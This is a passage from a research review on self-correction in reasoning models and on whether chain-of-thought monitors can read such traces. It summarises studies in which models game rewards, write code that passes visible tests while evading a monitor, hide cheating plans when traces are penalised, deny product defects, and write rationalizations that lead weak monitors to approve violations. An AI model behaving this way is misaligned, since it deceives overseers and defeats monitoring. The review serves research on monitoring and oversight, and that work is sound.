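*Backtracking is Decorative* also describes the mechanism in one model. The base model already had a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning so far is correct, and a part that produces the reversal word. Reinforcement learning added a gate that combines the sensor and the evaluator.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the internal activity of an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Steering DeepSeek's reasoning version of that model by adding this direction to its activity made it backtrack, but the same steering had no such effect on the original. The ordinary model contained a representation that it did not yet use for backtracking. This helps explain why training can amplify backtracking easily, and why a base model may still almost never write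 "wait".

The two accounts differ on how simple the mechanism is. According to *Backtracking is Decorative*, the gate is spread over many directions, and steering along a few cannot reproduce it. Ward and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, changed the rate of backtracking using a single direction. Both results could be right if the single directions act on another part of the mechanism, such as the evaluator, but no experiment has tested this.

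### A sign of doubt that changes nothing

A reversal can reflect real doubt without improving the answer. Suppose the model in the pens example works out that 14 × 12 is 168 but has low internal confidence in the result. It writes "wait", recalculates, gets 168 again and continues to 203. A probe would detect the doubt, and steering toward confidence would probably prevent the "wait", but the answer would be 203 either way.

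*Reasoning Theater* examines what a reversal shows about the model's state, while *Backtracking is Decorative* examines what it contributes to accuracy, so their results are compatible.

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) describes frequent retractions as a warning sign, because responses that contained them were less accurate. Later tokens also attended strongly and persistently to the points of revision, which suggests that the network draws on the revised text but does not show that the revision changed the answer.

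### Whether the model uses its own checks

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps, including checks. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, forced an answer immediately afterward, and recorded how much the probability of the model's original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier text intact and once with the earlier numbers altered as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

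$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lvert \Delta_{\text{intact}} \rvert + \lvert \Delta_{\text{altered}} \rvert\bigr)$$

The second condition makes this a fair test of a check, because a check that confirms 168 in an intact pens trace has nothing to correct. Suppose the earlier text is changed to "14 × 12 = 171", but the check still correctly reads "15 × 12 − 12 is 168". The model used the check if it answers 203 and ignored the check if it answers 206. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both.

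A step counted as decorative if its score was at most 0.005. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller model's AIME traces, only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

The method probably overstates how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer, because it forces the model to answer right after the step being tested, when it may still be far from a solution. If the model is stopped after "10 × 12 is 120", it may be unlikely to give the final answer, 203, whether the step says 120 or 123. The step would then score close to zero even though a later step depends on it. Later steps did tend to score higher, as expected if stopping early lowers the scores.

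Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy mostly intact, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for the score. This shows that the model can recover the answer from half the trace, but it doesn't show that the model could have produced that half alone, because the remaining text may include later results that the model could not have written without the deleted steps.

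In their steering experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding it to the activations at a check's tokens could make the model use a check it had been ignoring and correct an earlier error. Subtracting it could make the model disregard a step with wrong numbers that had misled it. The step's wording stayed the same in both cases, so a monitor cannot tell from the text of a correct check whether the model used it.

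### Reversals that leave no text

Latent reasoning models do much of their reasoning in internal activity instead of writing it out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activity through the same four layers repeatedly before producing each token. Its training used varying numbers of passes, so its output layers can turn the activity after any pass into a prediction. The researchers could therefore read the answer the model would give after each pass without training a probe.

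The experiment used 260 four-option questions, with 30 passes per question. A case counted as a reversal if one option led for at least three consecutive passes, another later led for at least three, and the second was the final answer. The model reversed itself in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. For example, when asked to classify starfish, the model first favored "fish" and then moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

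In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but the appropriate rate is 33% because there were three wrong options. The pattern is still clear, and they interpret it as a quick match on surface meaning that later passes correct.

The model moved to the correct answer in 52% of reversals. If the published breakdown covers every case, the model never abandoned a correct answer, and reversals corrected about half of the errors they started from. That would be much stronger evidence of useful backtracking than anything from written traces. But the breakdown may leave out cases where the model started from the correct answer, and calculating the net effect requires those cases.

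Cui and Ye say that the model is more accurate because it revises, but they compare different questions. They could have tested the claim by stopping the model at its first stable answer and comparing accuracy on the same questions with and without the later passes. The result also comes from one small model on short questions. It does establish that a network can settle on an answer and then change it without writing any text, and that researchers can observe the change in this design.

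## Testing whether monitors and people can judge revised reasoning

The most direct test of whether reversals help a monitor would vary only the reversals. A researcher could take the pens trace in which the model writes 158, then "wait", then 168, and make a copy that goes straight to 168. In other pairs, both traces would end in a wrong answer, but only one would include a useless "wait". If monitors judged one version more accurately than the other, the reversals would have to be the reason.

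A limited search of the literature found no experiment of this kind. Existing studies either compare models that differ in much more than how often they backtrack, or change something else the reader sees, such as the tone of the text or the answer supplied with it.

### Three kinds of monitoring test

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests that several later papers reuse. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes three kinds. An intervention test changes the prompt, then checks whether the model's behavior changes and whether a monitor can infer the influence. A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as with a particular theorem, and checks whether the monitor can find evidence of one of them. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can find signs of behavior that the result reveals. For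 example, if a program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of that.

None of these tests is about reversals, but Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. Reversals make a trace longer, so a monitor might do better on traces with many reversals simply because they show more working.

A model can also do well on these tests when some of its revisions don't appear in the finished text. Google's diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, refines each passage over several passes. The researchers asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining. After four passes, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three, it filled in its reasoning and corrected the answer to 8. The finished text contains only the 8. Yet monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma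 as with the comparable ordinary model, Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's traces were shorter. This may be partly because its responses on these tests spanned many passages, which it writes in order. The tests also didn't ask monitors to detect a change of answer.

### Necessary traces that leave out an influence

The case for monitoring rests partly on the idea that a model has to write down reasoning it can't do internally. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need its written reasoning to reach the answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer.

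One of their tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis based on a patient's characteristics and laboratory results. They compared how often a model gave the correct diagnosis with and without one item of information, such as the patient's sex. If $p_1$ is the rate with the item and $p_0$ the lower rate without it, the share of correct diagnoses that the item must have influenced is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

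Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. At least a fifth of the correct diagnoses then depend on that information, so at least a fifth of the traces should mention its influence. If only 2% do, the monitorability score is 0.02 divided by 0.2, or 0.1 out of a possible 1.

To rule out that the model was rationalizing an answer it already had, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a reasoning trace. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

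This is possible because a model may need to write out its working for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer without needing any written steps. Similarly, a model that reverses itself might need to write out the new calculation without ever writing down what caused the reversal.

The influences here led to correct diagnoses, so they were not misconduct. The result also depends on the assumption that a factor with a measurable effect is important enough for the trace to mention. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. Monitoring would therefore work better for a long, planned deception than for a slight bias.

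### Whether weaker models can follow a trace full of reversals

A monitor is often a weaker model than the one it oversees, so it matters whether weak models can follow a strong model's reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models working on problems from MATH, GPQA and the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

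They treated backtracking as a burden on the reader because it interrupts the argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted the steps where a model abandoned or revised an earlier approach. Its instructions excluded minor arithmetic corrections, so the pens correction would probably not count. The count is better for ranking traces than as an exact number. On 60 traces, Gemini's ranking correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' ranking, but the exact counts seldom matched. It can be unclear, for example, whether four suggested approaches in a row are four reversals, one or none.

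Their main measure, transfer utility, is how much a trace helps a weaker model solve the problem. They showed two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer openings of each trace and had them finish the solution. If $f(x)$ is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first $x$ percent, the score is the average

$$U = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x \in \{2,4,\dots,100\}} f(x)$$

A trace scores high if it helps from early on and low if it gives away the solution only in its last line. The table shows results for six of the models on MATH. In a separate test, Phi-3-Mini acted as a monitor, and the last column gives the share of the traces it flagged that were wrong.

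| Reasoning model | Tokens per trace | Reversals per trace | Transfer utility | Monitor's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 2,164 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,456 | 3.0 | 54.9% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,311 | 4.5 | 52.8% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,377 | 6.3 | 43.0% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 593 | 0.8 | 39.1% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 581 | 0.9 | 34.7% | 90% |

Several verbose models that backtracked often were the most useful to weak readers, while GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, was among the least useful. But the link between backtracking and usefulness varies by benchmark. The rank correlation between reversals and transfer utility, calculated from the paper's averages for all 12 models, is 0.70 on MATH, 0.11 on GPQA and −0.15 on the LSAT. Controlling for length reduces the MATH correlation to about 0.3, too small to distinguish from zero with so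 few models.

Some traces may also have helped by revealing the answer. When Roytburg and colleagues left out the openings that already stated it, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH.

In the monitoring test, small models read a whole trace and judged whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces were genuine failures. To make the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

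On MATH, Phi-3-Mini raised the fewest false alarms when monitoring the models with the most helpful traces. The rank correlation between transfer utility and the monitor's precision was 0.90 with inserted errors and 0.87 with genuine ones. After controlling for length, it was 0.84 and 0.48. With inserted errors on the LSAT, helpful traces again went with higher precision, but not with catching more of the errors. On GPQA, the correlation with inserted errors was 0.77, but it disappeared after controlling for length. Phi-3-Mini was barely better than chance on GPQA, probably because checking graduate-level science requires facts that a small model doesn't have.

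The same data allow a rough comparison between reversals and monitoring across the 11 models in this test. The rank correlation between a model's reversals and Phi-3-Mini's precision with inserted errors is 0.74 on MATH, 0.33 on GPQA and −0.16 on the LSAT. Controlling for length reduces the MATH figure to about 0.17. These results give no reason to think that reversals make a trace harder to monitor, but they don't show that reversals make it easier either.

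Roytburg and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, and the 12 models differ in size, training and writing style. A further limitation is that the researchers discarded any trace with an inserted error if it contained a phrase such as "I made a mistake", to avoid giving the monitor an easy clue. This would also have removed traces in which the model openly admitted an error and fixed it.

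### Whether a repaired mistake still counts

A monitor that checks every equation would probably penalize errors that the model has already corrected. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a checker that cannot tell an asserted equation from a retracted one, so a line such as "12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48" lowers the trace's score. In the pens trace, it would count "14 × 12 = 158" as false even though the model corrects it in the next sentence. The paper did not measure how often this happens, but it notes that models that often correct themselves would need a checker that recognizes retractions.

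People find these cases hard too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models independently marked the first false step in the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Under their rules, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is, even if the model later corrects it.

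In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

In 24 of the solutions, the final answer was correct but the reasoning contained an error. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it in a line of reasoning that it later abandoned. Eight monitors read these eight traces without a reference answer and flagged them 45% of the time on average. They flagged the two other common types of error in correct solutions 45% and 57% of the time, so there is no sign that repaired or abandoned errors were especially easy or hard to notice. But with only eight traces, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

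It is also unclear whether a monitor should flag these traces. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, a monitor that passes the repaired pens trace has missed an error. But if the monitor's job is to decide whether the reasoning supports 203, passing the trace is correct. An overseer who wants useful verdicts on self-correcting models has to specify whether the monitor should flag any error, even a repaired one, or judge only whether the reasoning supports the answer.

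### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Yeadon and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether monitors check reasoning at all when they know the right answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed traces a monitor flags and the share of sound traces it clears. Guessing scores 50%. The eight monitors averaged 63.7% without a reference answer and 79.6% when the prompt gave them an answer certified as correct.

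Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, which monitors flagged 30 percentage points more often. Detection of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged a trace whenever its answer differed from the reference would have scored 88.8%, well above the average monitor, even though it would have missed all 24 of those traces.

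The researchers then left each trace unchanged and swapped the reference answer. When seven of the monitors received a trace's own wrong answer as the certified answer, the share of flawed traces they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without a reference answer. The same monitor passed the trace in 55% of these cases when it had the false answer, compared with 1% when it had the true one. Even Anthropic's Fable 5, the most accurate monitor without a reference, flagged only 19% of the flawed traces with the false answer, down from 83% with no answer.

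The reverse swap paired 50 sound traces with wrong reference answers, and false alarms rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor identified a step inside the reasoning as the error, rather than the conclusion. A visible reversal would give such a monitor an obvious step to flag, although the study didn't test this. These flags would often be wrong, since Kou and colleagues found that "wait" also followed about a quarter of texts with no error.

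Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

One precaution is to withhold the model's final answer from the monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) does this with six of Guan and colleagues' tests. This only partly works, because the trace usually states the answer too. Using software, Roytburg and colleagues found the answer in 84% to 98% of correct traces, depending on the test.

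### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Monitoring only a model's conclusions would be less of a problem if correct answers nearly always came from valid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial word problems in which a program can verify every step. They trained small models from scratch only on valid solutions with no unnecessary steps.

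On problems of lengths seen in training, nearly all the answers were correct and came with valid traces. The longest test problems needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15. The model answered 58% of these longest problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had an invalid trace. Some of them may have been correct by luck, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

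More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's problems, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. A trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands still gets the right total, so a monitor that checked only the arithmetic would pass it.

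The models had 124 million parameters and never saw a correction during training, so the 31.6% figure is weak evidence about current reasoning models. In Yeadon and colleagues' sample from much stronger models, about 16% of the correct answers had an error in the reasoning, but only two of the 154 depended on a substantively faulty argument. Even so, Puduppully and colleagues show that this gap can appear without any incentive to hide something, and that it can widen as problems become less familiar.

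### Why good monitoring does not prove a faithful trace

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a model factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the trace helped. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. These results don't establish whether the traces were faithful.

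Their study of security analyses showed the opposite combination. The researchers found a direction in one model's internal activity associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model used. Yet the three-model jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even with the reference answer.

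Li and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and monitorability each need their own evidence. For reversals, this means forced answering cannot substitute for a test with a monitor.

### Rationalizations that persuade a monitor

A trace can also make a monitor's judgment worse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B one of several tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests or preferring immediate rewards to larger, later ones. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often, and in its traces it increasingly twisted or played down the principles to justify doing so. In one trace, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness.

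The monitor, an untrained copy of the same model, judged whether each response followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it flagged the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the response when it also saw the trace. The count leaves out any cases where the trace helped the monitor, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would have done better overall without traces.

The effect nearly disappeared with a more capable monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which reasoned before judging, was fooled in at most 2 of about 60 cases at every stage of training. Howe and Carroll don't consider this a full solution, because companies commonly use small monitors to save time and money. The models in the study are also far behind current ones, so the results don't show how a strong monitor would fare against an equally strong model.

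Howe and Carroll point out that a misleading trace could still be faithful. If a model starts from a preferred conclusion and looks for reasons to support it, a trace can persuade a monitor precisely because it records those reasons accurately. They did not count reversals. A trace that raises an objection and then dismisses it might seem more careful than one that never mentions it, but it is an open question whether this makes a monitor more likely to approve.

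### How people read flawed reasoning

The best available evidence on human readers concerns tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's judgment of whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The reasoning behind the judgment either contained a planted flaw or did not. Participants reported whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the judgment, and how much they would trust the system.

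| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers noticed contradictions and inventions much more often than missing steps. Language models given the same task showed a similar pattern. Readers' trust also correlated strongly (0.82) with their agreement with the verdict. Like the monitors that had a reference answer, readers seem to have relied heavily on whether the conclusion looked right.

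The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It had almost no effect on agreement or trust, so a survey about trust would not have shown that readers looked less critically at confident text.

This is a problem for the summaries that companies publish in place of raw traces. Li and colleagues warned that summarizing can remove a model's hedging and backtracking. Park and colleagues' findings suggest that people will check a summary less carefully if this makes it sound more certain.

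The experiment did not include reversals, and a "perhaps" is different from a retraction. Each participant also judged a single moral question, which is very different from reviewing long technical traces as an expert. Still, participants detected contradictions at a high rate, and many readers would probably notice if a trace gave 158 in one line and 168 in the next with no explanation. Adding "wait" explains the change, but nobody has tested whether readers would then check the new number more or less carefully.

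## How training and model design change what a monitor can read

How much a monitor can learn from a "wait" depends partly on what training rewarded. A developer can grade the trace, penalize its length, or grade only the answer. Model design also matters, because some models revise their work before any of it becomes finished text.

### Leaving the trace ungraded

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing plans to cheat that appear in a model's trace during training can teach the model to hide them while it goes on misbehaving. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites this research to explain why the company put no direct optimization pressure on the traces of these two open models. OpenAI wanted to let outside developers monitor the models and researchers study their traces.

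An ungraded trace can contain invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI advises developers to filter, moderate or summarize it before showing it to users. A summary may leave out the model's reversals. But when no grader reads the trace, training doesn't reward the model for sounding careful, so the model is less likely to write "wait" just for show.

### When the reward contradicts the instructions

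Grading only the answer does not guarantee an informative trace. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the output but contradicted the prompt. In the first task, the reward went to answers that exceeded the prompt's word limit. In the second, the model scored two chatbot responses that people had liked equally, and the reward favored the response from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the model wrote programs and earned the reward when they passed some but not all of the ten tests. Yan and Hewitt also trained control models with rewards that matched the instructions.

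By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards produced the rewarded violation 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor read each prompt and trace to judge whether the model was pursuing the stated task, and flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, the traces were mostly about staying within the limit, while the answers could be three times as long as allowed. In some of the programming runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

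A better monitor would have helped only a little. GPT-5.6-luna did slightly better overall than the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, but it caught no more violations in the Gemini task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company had made a response. Monitoring could also be hard without an open contradiction between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, two of the three models became even harder to monitor. The third became easier to monitor because its traces listed many topics to cover, which indicated that the answer would be long.

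Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the models state what they were being rewarded for, without telling the developer's system what was wrong with the reward. They had a language model write eight guesses about what the reward favored, based on outputs from the first training run and their scores. They kept the guess that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then restarted training with this guess in half of the prompts, but updated the model as if it weren't there, so the model learned to mention the reward on its own.

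After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the violations. One programming trace included the line "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still broke the instructions 79% of the time, so the method mainly exposed the misconduct. The method also caused false alarms on the control models. In the scoring task, the inferred description of the correct reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of response quality, and the monitor treated traces that repeated this instruction as evidence of cheating.

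Yan and Hewitt also tested how traces affect answers by giving traces from the trained models to the original, untrained model and letting it write the answer. In the word-limit task, traces from before and after the new method led to nearly the same rate of violations. The earlier traces had produced long answers by listing many topics, without mentioning that the model was meant to exceed the limit. A trace can therefore strongly affect the answer while giving a monitor little information about it.

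### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Another approach is to reward the trace for being informative, without asking a monitor to grade it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about what the model will output. For each prompt $x$, they sampled $n$ traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $z_i$ and its output $o_i$ is

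$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes two traces for the pens problem, one leading to 203 and the other to 193. If the single token "203" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If both traces make 203 equally likely, the reward is zero, however clearly they explain the sum.

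Training caps the reward at the 75th percentile within each group, so it concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing what it outputs after a given trace. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code in which a harmless phrase stood for a particular output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

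Anwar and colleagues first tested whether the method could undo the effects of a length penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then had another model score each trace from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On GPQA-Diamond, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction, and a control that rewarded longer traces was competitive with it.

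The length control did much worse when the original model had learned to hide something. In the second experiment, Anwar and colleagues started from a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The model often described a general solution in its trace, then wrote a program that contained the expected test answers. They counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

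| Training | Tokens per trace | Programs that cheat | Programs that are correct | Cheating programs caught | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Full method without the penalty | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

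The full method and the length reward produced traces of almost the same length, but the monitor caught nearly ten times as many of the remaining cheats with the full method. It still missed most of them. The larger gain came from a drop in cheating itself, and undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Anwar and colleagues call it "replacement" when the model changes both its trace and its behavior, as it did here. They call it "revelation" when the score improves because the trace exposes behavior that hasn't changed.

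In a third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B acted as a customer-support agent that had learned to deny product defects. Training reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. The traces did not get longer. Rewarding longer traces tripled their length but left the monitor's detection rate at 38.8%.

The reward could also have encouraged the model to copy its answer into the trace, which would raise the score without improving the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested for this by deleting the copies they detected and rerunning the monitoring tests. The results hardly changed, and traces that had never contained a copy showed the same advantage.

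On three sets of harmful requests, monitors read the beginning of a trace and predicted whether the final response would be safe. Training improved these predictions, and one explanation offered is that this was partly because fewer traces began with a plan to comply that the model later dropped. The model may have changed its mind less often, or it may have written down fewer plans it was not going to follow. In the first case, training for predictable traces would also remove some useful backtracking.

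More informative traces can also contain more text that has little effect on the answer. In a test on ethical questions, Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt pushed the model toward one answer, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 24% to 32%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The traces also more than doubled in length, and influential passages became less frequent within them, so a monitor had more text to search for each one.

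### Rewarding a model for naming its influences

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to say when something in the prompt had influenced them. They trained on pairs of prompts in which one prompt added something, such as a medical finding, a suggested answer, or a reason to deceive. Each pair had a target, the answer the addition was supposed to produce.

One of the three training methods was reinforcement learning with two separate calls to a judge model. The first call included only the final answer, and the judge checked whether it matched the target. The second included only the trace, and the judge checked whether the trace gave the addition as a reason and committed to the target.

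| Answer matches the target | Trace gives the addition as a reason and commits to the target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

The reward ties what the model says in its trace to what it does, but in the deception tasks the reward favors open misconduct over good conduct. The target in those tasks is a deceptive answer, so a model that resists the pressure and answers honestly gets 0, while one that deceives and explains why gets 4.

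The other two methods used a copy of the original model as a teacher and gave it private instructions to describe how the addition affected its decision. In one, the student learned from the teacher's written responses. In the other, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher supplied target probabilities for each token of the trace. Both methods also covered cases where the model rejected the addition or was not influenced by it.

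To measure the results, Fu and colleagues first had to correct a common reading of an existing score. The score, which Guan and colleagues introduced, divides the share of target answers that the monitor flagged by $R$, the minimum share that the addition must have caused. Fu and colleagues prove that this gives only an upper limit on how many of the caused answers the monitor caught. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the target answers and $r_c$ is the share of caused answers it catches, then

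$$\max\left\{0, \frac{f + R - 1}{R}\right\} \le r_c \le \min\left\{1, \frac{f}{R}\right\}$$

Suppose that out of 100 correct diagnoses, 20 depended on knowing the patient's sex and 80 would have been correct without it. A monitor that flags 90 of the 100 gets a perfect score by the upper limit. But the ten it missed could all be among the 20 that depended on the patient's sex, which would mean it caught only half of those.

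The experiments covered three models, three monitors and twelve tasks. Scores based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and training method, and scores based on the lower limit rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing for one method on Qwen3.5-9B to about 30 points for Mistral Small 3.2 after reinforcement learning. On single tasks, the two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one set of logic puzzles, the upper-limit score rose by 12 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6.

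In one example, the model has to advertise a privacy app that secretly collects data, and the prompt warns that downloads will fall if it does not promote privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its trace that it rejected this pressure, but its answer promoted privacy anyway. After training, the trace linked the decision to the demand for downloads, and all three monitors detected this every time.

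Such a statement could still be inaccurate, because the reward does not depend on whether the model would have answered differently without the addition. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish greater faithfulness. They also did not test how the trained models behave when told to hide an influence or evade a monitor.

### How these rewards might affect self-correction

None of these experiments rewarded reversals, so applying their results to self-correction is an inference. If a developer gave a bonus for every visible check, a model in the pens example would get the same bonus for writing "wait" and confirming a correct 168 as for correcting a mistaken 158. Confirming a correct answer is also easier, because the model doesn't have to make an error first. Training would probably fill the traces with needless checks, and "wait" would become weaker evidence of doubt.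 The word-limit traces show that a model can discuss a requirement in its trace and ignore it in the answer.

A developer could give a bonus only for verified repairs. It would force an answer just before the "wait" and another after the correction, and check that the answer changed from wrong to right. Confirming 168 would then earn no bonus. SCoRe's bonus is similar but compares two complete attempts. One weakness of forcing answers mid-generation is that a forced answer may be only a partial result. A model could also earn the bonus by making avoidable mistakes and then fixing them. It could even misdescribe the error it fixed and still get the bonus, because the test compares only the answers.

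Honest repair would barely change the reward under the objective of Anwar and colleagues. A trace that corrects 158 to 168 and one that starts with 168 both make 203 very likely, so they would earn about the same. The reward used by Fu and colleagues could favor a written reversal when a model plans to deceive but then answers honestly. If the model writes the plan in its trace and changes its mind silently, it loses 2 points. If the trace also records the change of mind, the judge should find no commitment to the deceptive answer, and the penalty would not apply.

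### Models that rewrite their drafts

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that Google's DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma can correct an answer between drafts without showing the correction in the finished text. To write the next draft, it receives the current one and, for each position, a blend of the tokens it considered likely. People can't read this blend directly because it is a list of numbers.

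The researchers restricted this blend to tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even in the first drafts, more than 85% of the tokens above that threshold matched the final tokens at that position or nearby, or were similar in meaning. A log of these tokens would therefore give an overseer a mostly readable record of the revisions.

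A log that includes discarded tokens can contain reasoning that the final text lacks. In one example, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A reader who knows the rule can reconstruct this 3, so little is hidden here, but the example shows that later calculations can depend on a token the model discards.

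The design also doesn't guarantee that the model will correct itself. In some cases, it settled on an early answer and kept it even after the reasoning had developed further. The researchers suggest that the model may be able to correct an answer only while it is still uncertain. They also warn that other designs, or large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning, could make the information passed between drafts much harder to read.

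### Models that repeat their layers

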